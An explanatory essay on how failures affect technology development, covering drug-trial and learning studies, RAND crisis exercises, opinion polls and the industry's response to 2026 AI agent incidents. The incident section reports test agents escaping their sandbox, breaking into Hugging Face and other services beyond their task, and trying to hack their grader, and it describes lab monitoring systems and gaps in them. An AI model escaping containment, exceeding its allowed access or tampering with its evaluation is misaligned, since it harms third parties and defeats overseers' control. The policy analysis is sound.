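Drug development shows more clearly how one company's failure affects another's plans. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied 10,639 projects from 1997 to 2014, each testing one drug against one disease. All had reached phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Companies generally announce when they end such a project, and competitors watch for the news.

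Krieger compared projects whose competitors had just failed with others of the same age, aimed at the same disease, whose competitors had not. The effect over the next six months depended on what the two projects had in common:

- If both drugs acted on the body in the same way and treated the same disease, the rate at which companies dropped projects rose by 109%.
- If they acted in the same way but treated different diseases, it rose by 17%.
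- If they treated the same disease in different ways, it didn't change on average.

A competitor's failure leaves a company more of the market, but it can also cast doubt on a method the two share. In these data, the doubt had the larger effect. In 2018, for example, Incyte reported that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, and Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

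Companies normally dropped only 1.2% of projects per quarter, so even with a 109% rise in that rate, they would still be continuing about 95% of projects six months after a closely similar one had failed. When Krieger also counted projects that companies had abandoned without saying so, the normal rate rose to 4% a quarter. If that rate doubled too, about 84% would continue after six months. He estimates that if companies had learned nothing from each other's failures, they would have dropped only about 5% fewer projects over the whole period.

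Companies were especially likely to continue in three situations:

- **Few competitors:** If a rival's drug for the same disease failed, and it worked in a different way, companies with few other competitors became more likely to carry on. The failure left them a larger share of the possible profits.
- **A more advanced project:** Companies whose drugs had reached phase III, the final stage of trials, didn't respond measurably to failures in phase II. They had better evidence of their own.
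- **Many others still trying:** When a similar drug failed against another disease, companies were much less likely to stop if many others were still testing the same method. They could expect more results soon, and might have taken the others' persistence as a good sign.

The leading AI developers sell similar products built with similar methods, so they most resemble the companies whose rate of stopping doubled. But a developer might dismiss a failure at a company with less advanced models, as the phase III companies did, or be reassured that many others are continuing.

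Two similar drugs can also fail independently at about the same time, making it look as if one company had learned from the other. Krieger found much the same pattern among projects too new to have finished their own trials, so independent failure is probably not the main explanation. He could not tell whether the companies were right to stop. Some may have given up a drug that would have worked, like the firms in Keller and Rady's model that abandon a good machine.

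### Who improves after failing

Not everyone who tries again learns from what went wrong. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied repeated attempts in three very different fields.

| Field | Data | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 776,721 applications for American medical research grants by 139,091 researchers | Funding |
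| Start-ups | 58,111 companies with venture capital | A stock market listing or high-value sale within five years of the first investment |
| Terrorism | 170,350 attacks by 3,178 groups | Killing at least one person |

If success were only luck, people's last failure before succeeding would be no better on average than their first. It was better in all three fields, though the evidence for start-ups is marginal. If everybody learned steadily, on the other hand, long runs of failures would be rare, and in fact they are common. Yin and colleagues therefore built a model in which people learn from only some of their past attempts:

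1. An attempt has many parts. In a grant application, these might include the budget and the preliminary results. Each part has a score between 0 and 1.
2. For each part, the person finds the best version among their last k attempts. Its score is x*.
3. They make a new version with probability (1 − x*)^α and otherwise reuse the best one. A new version takes time and gets a random score.

The number α measures how readily people leave a good part alone. If α is 0.5 and someone's best budget scored 0.96, they will rewrite it with a probability of 0.2 (the square root of 1 − 0.96), and the new version will almost certainly be worse. They can recover the good budget next time if they look back at several attempts, but not if they look back at only one.

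Two people with almost the same habits can end up with very different results because the model has a threshold at k = 1/α, which is two in this example. Someone who looks back at only one attempt soon stops improving, however often they try. Looking back at three is enough to improve as fast as someone who remembers them all, and the time needed for each new attempt eventually halves whenever the total number of attempts grows eightfold.

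Yin and colleagues couldn't see how many past failures anybody considered, so they tested the model's prediction about the time between failures. They compared people and groups that eventually succeeded with those that had failed and then made no attempt for at least five years. In all three fields, the time between failures shrank for those who would later succeed, but not systematically for the rest. The two groups' first attempts were about equally good, but the groups already differed by the time of their second failure. Both groups had failed about the same number of times in a row.

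The pattern fits the model, but it could have other causes. For example, a researcher with more assistants could resubmit an application sooner and write a better one. For grants, the improvement from the first attempt to the second is also not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). The model also leaves out forgetting and learning from other people's failures, both of which would matter a great deal in AI.

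Even so, it gives a reason to worry about how a failed AI company ends. If the staff scatter and nobody keeps the records, the next team may have to rediscover the faults and the parts that worked. The terrorism data suggest that attackers also learn from failure. Someone who tries and fails to make a weapon using AI may be closer to success the next time.

### Why some failures redirect and others deter

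The scanner scare and the nuclear accidents had opposite effects on invention. Patents for safer scanners more than doubled relative to other scanner patents. After Three Mile Island, Poberejsky and Gex estimate, the United States lost about $3 billion worth of nuclear energy patents.

A lack of safer reactor designs doesn't explain the difference. Makarin and colleagues cite estimates that older reactors would suffer core damage about 1,000 times in 100 million years of operation, and newer designs between three and 60 times. By Galasso and Luo's reasoning, fear should have led to a great deal of invention, but only if there were buyers for the new designs. A hospital that distrusted its old scanner still had patients to scan and could buy a better one, whereas a power company that distrusted reactors could build a gas plant instead. That took about two years, while American regulators took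 six or seven years just to approve a new reactor.

A failure seems most likely to redirect a technology when customers still want it and can soon get a safer version. Much of AI now fits this description, since many people depend on it and companies release new models every few months. Krieger's results also suggest redirection, because a failure mainly discouraged companies using the same method. After an accident with a language model, an AI company with a very different design might gain investors while its competitors lost them.

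However, redirection may not fix the most important fault an AI could have, which is that it would stop obeying people if it had the chance to take over. Scanner companies reduced radiation doses, which patients had read about and hospitals could measure. Customers can't measure how an AI would behave if it had that chance, so they can't easily pay more for one that would stay obedient.

Partial deterrence does not necessarily make people safer either. When democracies stopped building reactors, they came to rely on older ones with a higher risk of accidents. A ban on training new AI models could also make people less safe if companies kept selling old models and the new ones would have been safer. The ban would help if newer models were more dangerous.

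### Limits of the comparison

The failures in these studies all did limited harm. Even after Chernobyl, governments could still debate energy policy and economists could still count reactors. The studies, like the histories of other technologies, can only include disasters that someone survived to record.

Regulators were also in place before most of the failures. The FDA already approved scanners and required clinical trials before a drug could go on sale. Independent boards could stop a drug trial that was harming its volunteers. Companies must disclose their trials under various rules, so competitors often know what failed and roughly why. AI companies can often end an unsuccessful training run without telling anybody, so their competitors may repeat the mistake. If governments create an AI regulator only after the first accident, the response will probably be slower than the one to the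 scanner overdoses.

Most of the results are averages over many companies or people. When a drug company gives up on a treatment, another can continue, and when a researcher stops applying for grants, somebody else gets the money. If humanity loses control to an AI, nobody else can continue in its place. Even the fastest learners in Yin and colleagues' model need failures to learn from. The model also assumes that each new attempt is at the same kind of task, and Yudkowsky denies that this is true of the first critical try.

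## Opinion surveys and crisis exercises

Researchers can't yet compare countries that have had an AI disaster with countries that haven't, but they can ask people to imagine one. RAND, which published the prisoner's dilemma model of the AI race, asks officials to do this. Polling firms ask the public simpler questions, mostly about whether AI is moving too fast.

### RAND's simulated crises

RAND calls its exercises "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, another name for advanced AI). In a two-hour session, 10 to 16 people play the president's most senior security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Rich Girven of RAND reported that his team had run 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. He describes the aim as "not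 prediction but preparedness".

Robot Insurgency is the scenario closest to a failed first attempt. A report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials.

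In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide, are taking over factories, and don't communicate.

What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

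- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

A government could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help. In real life it might have to choose before it knew who was responsible, and a wrong guess could start a war during an AI emergency. Some measures made sense regardless, such as isolating data centres that might be infected. Once the players knew about the AI agents, every group said cooperation with China was vital and wanted a private channel for it set up in advance.

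In every run of the exercise, at least some players argued that defending against attacks like the one in the exercise would take more AI, and they wanted a plan for continuing research during an attack. The players did not conclude that the country should give up on AI. Smith and colleagues list five plans that players asked for, none of which would halt AI development. The organisers had asked how to respond to an attack, though, so players had little reason to discuss a ban. RAND separately describes eight imagined futures, and in one of them, "The Corked Bottle", the world does halt AGI development after a large AI malfunction.

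Players reacted in a similar way when the disaster was worse. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better monitoring for new diseases. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

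### When players believe the first to finish wins

The Two Moonshots scenario shows what people in the same roles think there is to gain from AGI, although it doesn't include an accident. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise. Players who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

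This fits Tan's claim that an accident won't slow rivals who still expect the winner to dominate. However, RAND didn't assign these beliefs at random, so players who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend an aggressive response.

European officials also hesitated to confront a developer they depended on. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. To act against its developer, ministers would have had to admit that they had supervised it badly and accept the economic cost of damaging a company they had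 paid to build up. They also had no reliable way to judge the danger without the developer's own assessment.

In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the ministers lost whatever influence they had because restricting FlowGPT would no longer have stopped the criminals. The officials still saw the crisis as a chance to win money and political support for lasting precautions, but found international negotiations too slow to help during the emergency.

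### Polls before and after July 2026

Pollsters could measure the effect of a real AI accident by asking the same question shortly before and after it. The break-in at Hugging Face became public in mid-July 2026, but polls that asked an identical question about slowing or regulating AI before and after that date are hard to find.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Views on regulation hardly changed between the two surveys. Because the second survey ended only days after the news broke, this mainly shows that opinion was steady beforehand.

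The share of respondents who opposed a new data centre in their area rose from 49% to 61% between the same two surveys, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. So attitudes to parts of the AI industry were changing fast before the accident could have had much effect. Anyone who measured only that question in March and September might have attributed this earlier change to the break-in.

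Polls by different firms can't show how a summer of AI accidents changed public opinion. In May, over 70% of Americans told The Economist and YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). In September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The accidents are unlikely to have reassured people, so the polls' different methods or wording probably account for much of the difference.

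Nearly all of the difference is among Republicans. In May, 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half in September. Democrats stayed at around three-quarters. President Trump has argued against slowing down, and some Republicans may have followed him. These two polls can't establish that, but they are a reason to look at each party separately when somebody repeats the question.

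Other September polls also found widespread concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey of 18–21 September, reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The share of Americans with a negative view of AI had already risen from 34% to just over 50% in the three years before May.

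A pollster could improve the evidence by repeating an earlier survey question. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), for example, asked 1,690 adults on 18–19 June how far they supported "requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems.

### Slower, but ahead of China

Most Americans wanted AI to slow down long before 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 poll of 1,001 voters in which 72% wanted slower development and 8% wanted it faster. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77% of Americans said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress. An accident can't add many people to a majority that large, though it could make those already in it care more. The industry sped up anyway, so a majority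 in a poll evidently isn't enough to slow it.

People also want conflicting things. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. They preferred to slow it down, yet most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

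Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February and found that they consistently chose rules over keeping America's lead when asked directly about the trade-off. They seemed readier to give up the lead than voters in the CBS poll, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because people can hope for both rules and the lead until they have to choose. After an accident, politicians would ask voters about safety if they wanted a pause and about China if they opposed one.

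An international halt could remove the conflict, but American voters were almost evenly split on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, 51% favoured coordination and 49% wanted the United States to act independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and the same share of Republicans preferred independence.

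### How people react when they hear about an accident

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they described an AI accident to a random half of respondents and compared the two halves' support for restrictions, either immediately or months later. Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, happened to do something similar on a small scale when it held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women on 28 and 29 July, then again on 13 and 20 August.

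In July the groups heard that the heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophe, which convinced many liberals but not conservatives. By August the full story of the break-in at Hugging Face had come out, and Engagious used it instead of the executives' warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed real.

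Engagious gave no figures, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the accident may not fully explain the shift in views. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in until the firm told them about it, weeks after it made the news, so it couldn't have alarmed them before then. Participants had already supported specific safety rules in July, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the story changed their view of the danger more than their view of the rules.

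A survey across seven countries gives some reason to think that greater fear would increase support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from one to seven. Those who thought AI was riskier agreed more strongly, and so did those who knew more about AI. But people who are cautious by temperament might both see more risk and want more rules, in which case making other people more afraid would increase support less than the survey suggests.

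An event can also have little measurable effect because its audience already agrees. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war rose only from 93% to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. These people had chosen to attend, and hearing about a risk is very different from living through an accident.

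### What would change forecasters' minds

Specialists' views may be harder to change than those of focus groups. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together.

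One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The forecasters expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. That is an average over both possible answers, so an alarming answer could close more of the gap. For example, if an alarming answer had a one in ten chance and would close the gap by ten points, while a reassuring answer would leave it unchanged, the average would be one point.

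This quantifies the disagreement Gwern described after Bing misbehaved. The two groups had time to argue in detail, but their views didn't get much closer. A government advised by both after a failure would probably still get conflicting advice. No published forecast seems to cover what governments or developers would do after a serious AI failure.

### From answers to conduct

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. Polls may overstate support for slowing AI in a similar way, because people who say they support it don't have to give up a chatbot or see their pension fund lose money on AI shares.

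Alarm also fades. In 2011, 43% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they wanted stricter gun laws. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, the figure rose to 58%, but it had fallen to 49% by the following October. Around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers in those months, yet a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate in April 2013. If alarm about AI follows the same pattern, supporters of new rules will have a few months to pass them.

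The officials in RAND's exercises didn't have to live with the consequences of their advice either. The exercises lasted two hours, and players could recommend shutting down infrastructure without hearing from anyone who had lost power. In the second half, they also learned for certain that AI agents were responsible, which real investigators might take months to establish. The European players hesitated to turn against a fictional company, and a minister whose career depended on a real one would probably hesitate longer.

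But exercises could also underestimate how far governments would go, because 26 deaths in a briefing are less frightening than real ones. In 2019 the World Health Organization advised countries generally not to close their borders in an influenza pandemic. By April 2020, most countries had at least partly closed their borders in response to a different virus.

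## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what followed

Since July 2026, AI companies and governments have had real accidents to respond to, so there is a record of what they did as well as what they expected to do. The accidents caused little harm and the record covers less than five months, but this is the closest anyone has come to observing the developers of advanced AI fail and then decide whether to continue.

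In July, a group of AI agents escaped from a controlled environment where OpenAI was testing them. They broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nobody had asked the agents to attack these services, which were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them.

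Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the break-in was a warning shot, though someone who expects OpenAI's repairs to work could see it as an expensive bug.

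Other developers, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents, and Amodei wants every leading AI company to act as if the break-in had happened to it. OpenAI has also found more cases in its own records. By late October it had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

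### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon let them run code again in a more limited way, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a longer interruption. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for customers for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives a score for each result. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company looked for more evidence that its models were aligned. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout.

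OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in at Hugging Face and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules define as critical. A different unreleased model had carried out the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI might therefore have paused in August even if its agents had never escaped.

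In September another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

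Outsiders have only partly checked this. On 22 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

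OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*. So customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for a new model.

### What the new safeguards cost

OpenAI's new safeguards may slow it down more than its pauses did. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as an earlier model, Sol. Automated detectors flag suspicious activity and pass it to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely violation of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

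OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. If a developer with a fixed number of chips monitored everything, it would have to do about 17% less work, the equivalent of stopping for two months a year. OpenAI's actual loss must be smaller, because it doesn't monitor everything this way. But the loss continues for as long as the rule does, whereas a pause ends after a few weeks and the company can then try to catch up.

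Some research also had to wait until engineers could move it to safer systems. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused for this reason on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the accident temporarily gave that work an advantage over research into more capable models.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can act by themselves and deceive people, so he now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

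The break-in was one of his two reasons for changing his mind. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators much the same access as its own employees have.
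2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised evaluators the same access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Withholding abilities would delay advanced AI much less than slowing research would, because a developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

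Both companies took one weekend to pledge full access for evaluators. They have since let evaluators in, but with less access than they promised, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks that even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, and that it finds the arrangement expensive and annoying.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic halted some of its cybersecurity evaluations in August and later took larger voluntary measures, which Amodei (2026) described on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most prominent was delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that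 anyone would need to copy it. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied by January.

The other measures included:

- **Staff:** Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to work on safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving.
- **Security:** The company fixed more than 18,000 internal weaknesses and began training sensitive models on isolated computers.
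- **A waiting period:** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into more capable models.

The details about staff and security come from UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), which also reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay. These projects will make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

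It is doubtful whether the delay counts as a response to the accidents. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused it. But in September he had cited the break-in as a reason for the whole industry to slow down, so the break-in probably had some influence.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become. The week before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure progress for a coordinated slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*).

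Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so rivals could compare how quickly theirs was falling if they tested their models on the same text. But they could keep to a limit on perplexity and still make their models more capable through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

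### What governments did

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results.

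Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that nobody can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". In June, before the break-in, he had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September accord as an apparent move in the opposite direction, towards letting companies police themselves. If so, the government moved away from its June approach even after a summer of accidents.

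After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the accord. Companies would hire auditors and set up internal teams by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines will make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but that company still won't face a penalty.

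Older laws do carry penalties. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts connects the increased pressure from federal agencies to the recent breaches. But Axios reported that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July break-in. People could easily overstate the break-in's influence, as they overstated Three Mile Island's role in the collapse in reactor orders.

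California and New York also have laws on the most capable AI. Both were passed in 2025, so neither was a response to the break-in, though New York's could be mistaken for one because it takes effect in January 2027. Even a binding law can leave a company a lot of freedom. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the California law and has a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

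On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. The force has 120 days, until around the start of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The new dialogue between the United States and China may be the most direct answer to an international AI accident. The two countries agreed to it in late September and planned to hold the first meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before a summit in Shenzhen that the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise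 had wanted such a channel before a crisis began.

None of those aims would limit how fast either country develops AI. Alberto writes that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. That suspicion is hard to dispel because Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. In early December Trump was still saying that nobody could put the brakes on AI, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

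### What did not slow down

Companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's call to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a critic of Anthropic. By late November, Google had released Gemini Neon, and OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and Sol.

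Research seems to have sped up. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI assistance, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

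A developer working at twice last year's speed would still make 92 weeks' worth of last year's progress in 52 weeks, even if it stopped completely for six of them. Anthropic has delayed only one stage of work on one model.

By November, people in the industry were alarmed by AI's successes as well as its failures. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kahn reports that the proof, along with evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, spooked many of them. The same results would also attract investors.

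Money was plentiful too, despite the fall in AI shares on 20 November. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that before its share sale Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row and was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. The sale was the largest of its kind ever. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, so the delay evidently didn't frighten investors. Nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the delay, because Anthropic joined a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

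### How long each response lasted

| Response | What stopped or changed | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for customers | 2 weeks | Delay |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Delay |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Delay |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A newer version came out in November | Delay |
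| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Delay, though no incident directly caused it |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to build more capable ones | 14 days for each model | Delay |
| Monitoring, isolation and outside evaluators | How companies train and test their models | No end date | Redirection |
| White House accord | Auditing and board oversight | First deadline 31 December | Redirection, if companies comply |
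| US–China dialogue | Communication about incidents | No end date | No change in pace |

Every pause that has ended was short compared with pauses in other technologies. OpenAI's two pauses in training add up to 25 days, while Uber stopped testing self-driving cars for nine months after one of them killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. But Herzberg's death was far worse than anything that happened at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's engineers could change software on their own computers without a regulator's permission.

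Anthropic's longest recent delay began before the July accident. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. Developers will sometimes delay a model because they are worried about what it can do, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The incidents have changed companies' procedures more than their technology. Companies now isolate their models better, monitor them more closely and give a few outsiders access. They still build large language models and train them by much the same methods. No company abandoned a design the way airlines abandoned airships, and no new leader took over because the old one had an accident.

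### Whether the companies mean what they say

Anthropic faces the strongest suspicion of self-interest. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown would tend to preserve that lead, and new regulations can be easier for a rich company to follow than for a small one. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned AI companies against using safety to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

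Tech Trenches makes the more specific complaint that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. The company alone decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work, making it exempt from the 14-day rule. The delay was also already public by 30 November. Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October in the document it filed before selling shares, where it warned investors that safety measures could make it fall behind competitors. After the sale, the delay was presented as evidence of leadership rather than as a risk.

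The filing also counts in Anthropic's favour. False statements in such a document can get a company into legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic had taken several other costly steps, including moving many researchers to safety work. Amodei argues that six weeks is a long time when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

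Anthropic probably had mixed motives. It may be worried about its models and also glad of the publicity. Its motives matter less for judging the delay, which postponed the training run whatever the reason, than for predicting what the company will do when caution becomes expensive. In November it could delay a model and keep selling its existing ones while its share price rose, so it hardly had to choose between caution and profit.

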